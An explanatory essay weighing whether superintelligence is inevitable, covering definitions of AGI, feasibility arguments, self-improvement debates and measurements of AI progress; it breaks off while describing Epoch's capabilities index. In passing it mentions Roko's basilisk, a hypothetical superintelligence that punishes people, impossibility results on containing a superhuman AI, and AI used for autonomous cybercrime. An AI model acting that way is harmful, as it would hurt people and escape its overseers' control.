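# Is superintelligence inevitable?

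## What would it mean for superintelligence to be inevitable?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but companies are openly trying to. Meta, for instance, set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Many of the people who build, fund or fear advanced AI say superintelligence is certain to arrive.

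Other ideas depend on that certainty. One is fatalism, the view that effort is pointless because what will happen will happen anyway. Another is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Whether the certainty is justified depends a good deal on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word for claims of very different strength.

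### Superintelligence and AGI

Much of the talk about inevitability concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. AGI is a machine that matches people across most cognitive work, but writers differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the standard of a well-educated adult and proposes measuring AGI with a score from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that people take. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

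One definition of AGI is financial. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects rival definitions, cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count OpenAI as having reached AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could earn that much while falling well short of an educated adult in some respects, and a system that matched the adult might never earn it.

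Superintelligence is far above all of these. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks, whereas it compares AGI with a single ordinary person. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, describes the minimum as a great many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed, with enormous memory and excellent coordination.

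Superintelligence requires breadth as well as high performance. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of AI performance whose top level is a system that outperforms 100% of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a version of the scale with separate columns for narrow and general systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are both at the top of the narrow column. The top of the general column is artificial superintelligence, which the table lists as not yet achieved. A machine that beats every living chess player doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, because it far exceeds people in only one domain and the definition requires virtually all of them.

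A claim about AGI therefore does not automatically apply to superintelligence. For example, a survey estimate of 2040 for AGI is not an estimate for superintelligence. Superintelligence does imply AGI, because anything that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains also matches them in most, so superintelligence by a given date can never be more probable than AGI by that date. Getting from AGI to superintelligence requires the further premise that people or machines can improve a human-level system, or copy it and speed it up, until it far exceeds human ability. That premise may well be true, but it needs its own argument. Even if it is true, people might build AGI and decide not to go further.

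### Two statements of inevitability

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dinner with Cade Metz of The New York Times in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman compared the company to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, and paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who led it: "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz described the dinner in a profile carried by the NZ Herald (2023), and wrote that Altman believes AI will happen one way or another.

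Read literally, the remark implies that if people can make something, they will. It would be unfair to expect rigor from a remark made over dinner, and Altman was talking about AGI, not superintelligence. But many people make the same inference, and Bostrom's technological completion conjecture states it more carefully. Metz also reported that OpenAI's contracts with its investors reserved the board's right to shut the technology down at any time. That is consistent with Altman's remark, because the board could stop only its own company. But it does mean that "one way or another" has to be a claim about the whole field, whatever any single developer decides.

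The other statement comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants faster technological progress and faster AI progress above all. Its manifesto says that the engine of "technocapital", roughly markets and technology driving each other on, "cannot be stopped". *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés's account of the movement's spread through Silicon Valley, quotes the line. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, told her that inevitability is a key part of much of this thinking and that the story of progress behind it struck him as ahistorical.

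The e/acc movement's argument starts from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeared in the newsletter of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. It argues, roughly, that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more usable energy and turn more of it into entropy. Life is one such form, and evolution favours the forms that replicate best. Intelligence helps life find resources, and capitalism does something similar for a whole civilisation by steering resources to the organisations that are useful to it. It concludes that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc expects intelligence to move onto non-biological hardware along the way.

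Even if all of that is right, it yields only a statistical tendency across possible futures, with no date attached and no guarantee for any particular planet. The notes also imply that the process is at least partly under human control. They say that over-regulation slows progress, that a civilisation that tries to hold itself in a static state invites catastrophic failure, and that one goal of e/acc is to help the process accelerate.

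The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar point in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), asking why anyone would bother to convince others if AGI is inevitable. An accelerationist can reply that persuasion changes when the technology arrives and who benefits from it, but not whether it arrives. That reply is coherent, but an accelerationist who gives it can't also claim that the date is fixed.

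### Four claims in one word

At least four claims go by the name of inevitability:

- Superintelligence is possible.
- Superintelligence is very likely.
- Superintelligence will happen eventually.
- Superintelligence will happen soon, whatever anyone does.

The weakest claim is that superintelligence is possible, which does not imply that it will exist. A technology is possible in principle if no law of physics, logic or computation rules it out. It is possible in practice if people can build it given real limits on knowledge, money, energy and time.

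Superintelligence could be very likely without being inevitable, just as a 90% chance of rain leaves a 10% chance that it stays dry. The claim that it is very likely also needs a date before anyone can check it, because "very likely by 2035" and "very likely by 2500" require quite different evidence.

The claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually sets no deadline, so no number of years without it could refute the claim. Over a long enough future, even a small yearly chance becomes near certainty if it stays steady. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a century and a better than 99.9% chance within a thousand years. But if humanity dies out, or settles into a lasting arrangement that drives the yearly chance towards zero, the total chance can stay well below 100% for ever.

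The claim that superintelligence will happen soon whatever anyone does is much stronger, because it adds a deadline and leaves no room for human choice. Only this claim, if true, would make resistance useless for people alive now. Lovely makes the same distinction. He grants that if humans last for many millennia, nobody can know that they will never build AGI, but he takes those who call it inevitable to mean that AGI is imminent and resistance futile. In conversation, people can easily assert the strong claim and then, when someone objects, defend only the claim that superintelligence will happen eventually, or that it is possible.

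### Inevitable within how many years?

In the blog post *On Inevitability* (August 2026), Fernando Borretti argues that the word "inevitable" "quantifies over the entire future of humanity", and on that timescale almost anything will happen, including human extinction, if only because of thermodynamics. His main target is the inference from what will happen eventually to what people should do now. It may be true that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, but it does not follow that people should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since one is going to die someday, one might as well die now.

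Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. He thinks that claim is false, mainly because so few companies can advance the technology and each step costs them so much, but people who disagree can still use his term.

The term is more useful with a stricter definition than he gives it. We can call an event n-inevitable if it will happen within n years under every course of action open to people. Anything 10-inevitable is also 50-inevitable, but the reverse does not hold, so showing that superintelligence is 50-inevitable would not show that it is 10-inevitable. To show that it is not 10-inevitable, a critic needs to identify only one available course of action that would prevent it for ten years, and does not have to show that people will take it.

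Most of the real disagreement is then about what "available" means and who "people" are. An engineer at one company may be right that her resignation wouldn't change whether superintelligence arrives, but several governments acting together could still control whether it does. Two people who agree on every technical fact about AI may therefore disagree about whether superintelligence is inevitable, because one thinks such joint action is politically hopeless and the other thinks it is merely difficult.

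### Three conditions

Superintelligence will exist within n years only if three conditions hold. First, it must be feasible in practice within that time, assuming people keep working on it. Second, no catastrophe or stagnation can end development first, such as a major war or an economic collapse that leaves nobody able to pay for the work. Third, people must not choose to withhold it, whether through law, treaty or the developers' own decisions.

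Write F for feasibility, C for continued development and N for the absence of deliberate withholding. The probability that all three hold is

P(F and C and N) = P(F) × P(C | F) × P(N | F and C)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(C | F) is the probability that development continues given that superintelligence is feasible within the period, and P(N | F and C) is the probability that people do not withhold it given that it is feasible and development continues. The product is the probability of superintelligence within n years if the three conditions are enough to produce it, and an upper bound on that probability if something else is also needed.

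If each of the three steps had a 90% chance, a number invented for illustration, the chance of all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. So someone who is quite sure of every step should still leave a more than one in four chance that superintelligence does not arrive by the date.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps affect one another. If superintelligence becomes feasible within ten years, progress will have been very fast. Fast progress may cause accidents and public alarm, which make deliberate restraint more likely, but it also raises the profits at stake, which makes restraint harder. An estimate of N that assumes slow and uneventful progress should therefore not go into the product.

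Multiplying probabilities like this can also mislead in the sceptic's favour, because splitting the story into more steps can lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each come to about 35%. But the more steps there are, the more likely it is that some are unnecessary, or that success at one makes the next nearly certain. The feasibility condition can be met by several routes, so it doesn't fail just because one method does. The three conditions help locate a disagreement, but they don't show that the probability is low.

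### Probable, close and still avoidable

The product is 100% only if every factor is, and even that would not be enough to make superintelligence inevitable in the strict sense. If it were certain that people will choose not to withhold superintelligence, the outcome would be certain but would still depend on their choice. Similarly, a traveller who is sure to board the flight she has booked could still stay at home. For superintelligence to be n-inevitable, withholding it would have to be impossible or fail whenever people tried it.

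In the illustrative figures, if nobody withholds the technology, the last factor rises to 100% and the probability of superintelligence becomes 81%. This is a conditional forecast. If people successfully withhold the technology for the whole period, the probability is zero, even though nothing about the machines has changed. The 73% is a weighted average of those two cases, so it is partly a prediction about human behaviour. Someone can think superintelligence is probable because they expect people to let it happen, and still consistently believe that people could choose otherwise.

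Someone can also think superintelligence is close without thinking it inevitable. Borretti, who denies that it is inevitable, writes that AI went in five years from barely stringing a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime, and he wants to prevent the construction of superintelligence because he takes the prospect seriously. *Keep the Future Human* calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, a proposal that would have little urgency if both were centuries away. Lovely argues in The Guardian that it matters a great deal whether AGI is built in five, 20 or 100 years, and that people have more control over the timing than AGI's promoters admit.

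## Is it proven that machines can, or cannot, far exceed human intelligence?

Nobody has proved that machines can far exceed human intelligence, or that they cannot. There is good reason to think a machine could match human intelligence, because people are physical systems themselves. The case that a machine could go far beyond it is weaker, and depends on arguments about speed, copying and self-improvement that philosophers and computer scientists still dispute.

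### The brain as evidence

The simplest argument for feasibility starts from the human brain, a physical object that runs on about 20 watts. Since the brain is intelligent, no law of physics prevents matter from having human-level intelligence. Extending the argument to computers requires the further premise that a computer can do whatever a brain does when it turns what a person sees and hears into what the person says and does.

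The usual support for that premise comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, sets out the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything that any physical system can. As far as physicists know, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer given enough time. If this is right, some program on an ordinary computer would behave as a brain does.

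The thesis hasn't been proven, and it would be false if physicists found a process that no computer could simulate. Simulation could also take too long to be practical, because an ordinary computer may need exponentially more steps than the quantum system it simulates. That matters little if the brain's intelligence doesn't depend on delicate quantum effects, and most neuroscientists assume it doesn't. But even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could find it or run it in practice.

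Fox thinks no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can compute. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, people face both limits too, so neither limit would keep machines from exceeding human intelligence.

### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so it seems that engineers, who have foresight and can study the result, should be able to produce intelligence too. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a serious problem with this argument, called an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve would live on one of those rare planets, and would see exactly what they would see if it evolved everywhere. So we may learn very little about how hard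 intelligence is to produce from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. More observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so this preference cancels the selection effect. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and the objection keeps much of its force.

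Some evidence holds up on either view. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that crows or octopuses would. Such cases suggest that the early steps towards intelligence are not extremely unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the later steps to language and science, which only one lineage has taken.

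Computing power is another difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution's search on computers would remain out of reach even after another century of steady hardware improvement. Engineers would have to find shortcuts, and we can't tell from evolution how many exist.

### Chalmers's argument

Neither brains nor evolution has produced anything superintelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to bridge the gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at or above the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

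1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could be sound even if superintelligence were far from 10-inevitable.

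A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His conclusion is therefore a forecast of what will happen if there are no defeaters.

Chalmers uses the arguments from the brain and from evolution to support the claim that there will be AI. To get from AI to AI+, he argues that people will probably build AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because engineers can write a better program or train a larger system. Having children is not, since parents can't refine the process to get cleverer children each time. Copying a brain into software may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

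The step from human-level machines to more capable ones is plausible but not certain. It would be a strange coincidence if the best achievable machine were exactly as capable as the best human. But a method can produce improvements for a while and then stop, and a system that learns from human work might be much harder to improve once it has learned most of what people know.

The final step, from AI+ to AI++, relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After 73 generations, the machines are a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.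 Both sequences begin with the same 10% improvement, so seeing machines improve themselves once wouldn't show which sequence they were on.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is weak. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't invent the computer.

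### Speed and copying

Machines might also exceed human intelligence without any better design. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles. If engineers had a program that thought as well as a good scientist, and could run it a thousand times faster, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day. They could also copy it. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a million copies of the program would need only the hardware to run on.

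These are the most convincing routes past the human level, because they require little beyond a human-level machine. But they assume that such a machine would be cheap to run. If the first one needed a whole data centre to run, nobody could run a million copies until costs fell.

Whether speed and numbers amount to superintelligence is less clear. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh observes that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Unlike a dog, a human-level machine could do science and invent better methods. But copies of one mind share its blind spots, and a thousand competent physicists might never have the idea that one exceptional physicist has. Speed and copying make it very plausible that machines could outperform any individual person, though superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may also require a better quality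 of thinking.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest mathematical argument against intelligent machines uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for proving statements from them. If a formal system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that it can't prove, known as its Gödel sentence. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine is such a system and so can't prove its Gödel sentence, but a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, which contradicts the physical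 Church–Turing thesis.

Most logicians reject the argument, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but nobody knows how to check it for a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind, and people contradict themselves often enough to make its consistency doubtful.

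Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine could still far exceed people at medicine, engineering or strategy, because none of these requires recognising Gödel sentences. And if brains use some non-computable physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too.

Mathematicians have proved many other limits on machines. The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* covers results on undecidable problems, on containing an AI and on predicting what a superhuman AI would do. A theorem that people couldn't contain or predict a superhuman machine would be a concern for its owners, but it wouldn't prove that building one is impossible.

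### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their reasoning. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognitive functions in software, and that this requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They say no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on a long history and not only on its latest state, and because averaging over many observations discards information that matters. They think an approximate model would also fail because its errors would grow exponentially.

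The argument depends on the claim that building intelligence requires emulating a brain. Rapaport, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI, disagrees. Most AI researchers want a system that gets results similar to a brain's, by whatever method works. People have also built many things they can't model exactly, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines and computers as complex systems.

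Their standard of success is also too high. They write that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI acting in natural environments. But people act in those environments all the time, despite having partial knowledge and making mistakes. A self-driving car is better than a human driver if it causes fewer serious accidents, even without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

Rapaport also finds the word "impossible" ambiguous in the book. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that *existing* mathematics can't model complex systems, and then conclude that no mathematics ever could. They compare their claim to the halting problem, where it is proven that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They offer no comparable proof, though they give what may be reasons for doubt. They argue that the necessary discovery would have to be even more far-reaching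 than calculus, and they cite eminent physicists who thought such an advance impossible.

A weaker version of their point holds. Some systems are so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody, not even a superintelligence, could forecast them far ahead. That limits what a superintelligence could achieve, but it could still be far better than people at everything else.

### The intractability proof

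Landgrebe and Smith lack a mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle reproduce it, but they deny that this makes it practical. Their theorem concerns attempts to produce human-like behaviour by learning from data. They conclude that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future.

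They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as the work requires, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors. Any machine learning method, existing or future, is available for free. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

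Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The length of the situation's description is n, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

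This is a very low bar. Suppose there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, so a random choice is right 50% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and the margin is 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points, the program has to be right only 50.1% of the time. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

According to the theorem, the task is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Intractable problems can quickly become impossible to solve in practice. If the number of steps doubled with every extra bit, a 300-bit problem would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

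The proof shows that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives sample questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

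Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as human behaviours, and then test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If it didn't, even after many attempts, there would almost certainly be no perfect predictor. A fast way to learn human-like behaviour would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no fast way to learn such behaviour.

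The result assumes that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, even by algorithms that make random choices. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all computer scientists believe it. The result also assumes that Ingenia's method has to work on any samples it receives, including samples that have nothing to do with people.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this second assumption is unjustified. The informal description of the problem is about human behaviour, whereas the proof is about any data that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* pattern in such data, which leaves open whether a fast method could learn the particular patterns in what people do.

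Guerzhoy supports the objection by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics still works, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, but neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task.

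Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Learning methods also have inductive biases, meaning they find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the networks that learned ImageNet had a structure well suited to images. A method that fails on arbitrary data may therefore do well on data from people.

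One possible defense of the proof is that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including algorithms that scramble information so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and rarely do this unaided. If they write down their intermediate steps, those steps can be included in the training data, which may make learning easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, a machine's failure to predict the output is little evidence about its intelligence.

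The objection is very hard to answer without a new theorem about human behaviour, which the original proof does not contain. Even a repaired proof would cover only machines that learn to act like people. A superintelligence wouldn't have to be human-like, just as Stockfish became much stronger than any human chess player without having to play like one.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn in practice, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved that AGI is inevitable.

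### From the human level to far beyond it

People could accept that human-level machines are possible and still doubt superintelligence. Walsh is close to this position. He expects machines to surpass people but doubts that self-improvement will then cause runaway growth in their intelligence.

One of Walsh's reasons is that the human level may not be a special threshold. Nothing obvious should happen when machines pass it, any more than when they pass the level of a chimpanzee. The best reply draws on a point the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. The human level therefore matters because human-level machines could take over the research. Walsh answers that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's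 own ability to do it. People have long been intelligent but have barely improved their own brains. However, people can't easily edit their brains, whereas engineers can edit a program, and so could another program.

Walsh also argues that faster computers help little with some problems. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can increase n by only about 10 in the same time. This limit applies to exact solutions in the hardest cases. People manage with approximate solutions, and a machine that found better ones could still far outperform them.

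Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made a broader case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that belief in an imminent superintelligence depends on five assumptions, none of which has good evidence behind it:

- AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
- People can make human intelligence in silicon.
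- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly points out that intelligence has many dimensions, so plotting machine progress on a single curve is misleading. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic without being smarter than anyone overall. But a machine could be far ahead on every dimension that matters, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't assume a single scale. Kelly may also be right that human minds are less general than they seem, but superintelligence doesn't need perfect generality. A large set of specialised systems that worked well together might qualify.

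Kelly mainly doubts that silicon could run an exact copy of human thinking at a practical speed. He thinks doing so may require something very like human tissue. This is a good objection to emulating a brain, but it has less force against machines that think in other ways.

Intelligence surely can't grow for ever, because everything physical has limits. But that doesn't show that the limit is close to the human level. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and there is no particular reason to think they are near the best that physics allows.

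Kelly's last and most troublesome doubt is about "thinkism", his word for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Curing a disease takes trials on living bodies, and a faster mind can't make cells grow faster. Similar delays could slow the creation of a superintelligence, because AI research also depends on experiments, new chips and factories, but they wouldn't prevent it.

### Does self-improvement keep going?

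Thorstad makes the most detailed case against rapid self-improvement. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach the human level, but denies that there is good reason to expect them to improve themselves quickly until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinarily good evidence.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry spent vastly more on research, whose productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive too, whoever does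 it, because the easiest discoveries come first.

Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that can't be sped up, no improvement to the other steps can make it more than ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power, and a delay in one can hold up the rest. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

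Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

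How much these objections matter depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system does its own research, so the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. Suppose also that its intelligence would double in a year if it kept improving at its starting pace. The table shows how long the system would take to become a thousand times as intelligent under four assumptions about recalcitrance.

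| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | About 1 year |
| Stays constant | About 7 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | About 1,000 years |
| Rises in proportion to I² | About 500,000 years |

These figures are only illustrative, and a thousandfold increase in intelligence has no agreed meaning. But they show that the same starting point can lead to superintelligence within a year or take longer than our species has existed. Bostrom's fastest scenario assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which he draws from the history of computer hardware. He supposes that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. The history therefore suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

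The first of two good answers to Thorstad is that research effort can rise along with difficulty. The chip industry kept its pace for decades by adding researchers, and machines that do research could add researchers far faster by copying themselves. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, and evidence about difficulty alone can't settle that.

The second is that linear progress on a test can hide large gains in ability. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so steady gains in Elo raise the ratio exponentially. Such gains took chess programs from losing to amateurs to beating every human. However, most work lacks the clear rules and instant feedback of chess.

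Even if all of Thorstad's objections are right, superintelligence could still arrive slowly. He acknowledges that they don't show that rapid self-improvement is physically impossible. They are strongest against the claim that superintelligence must follow soon after human-level AI.

### What is still unresolved

No accepted proof shows that superintelligence is impossible. The arguments that it is possible support human-level machines much better, because the human brain is a working example of human-level intelligence and there is no working example of superintelligence.

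Three questions remain open. The first is whether people can find a program with human-level abilities at a cost they can afford, since neither the brain nor the physical Church–Turing thesis gives a method for finding one. The second is how far the limits lie above the best human performance. The answer may be very different in mathematics, where a machine can check its own work, than in politics or medicine, where it has to wait for real-world results. The third is whether machines that do AI research would increase the research effort faster than the remaining problems became harder.

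## Does progress so far show that it will be built?

AI has improved very quickly, and at one leading developer the pace seems to have roughly doubled since late 2025. This makes it more likely that superintelligence is feasible in practice within decades, and perhaps much sooner, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it. Most measurements cover tasks that people can already do and a computer can mark, and a large panel of experts still puts the chance that even AGI won't arrive this century at about one in five.

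### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR timed people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model, which we can write as

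P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability is a quarter as long.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. By then, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the error margins of the old ones. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

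The tasks then became too easy to measure the best models reliably. The original set ran from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that were unreliable. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours may fit the results almost equally well.

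In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

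Progress varies between fields too. In July 2025 METR estimated that the best models had a horizon of only about two minutes when operating a computer through its screen, compared with over an hour on software tasks. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported that its new model scored 89.3% on part of a newer computer-use test. AI can evidently catch up within a year or so in a field where it is far behind, though that doesn't guarantee it will do so in every field.

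### Broader tests

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit the results. This lets it compare models that were evaluated on different tests. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 points to one 2024 model and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

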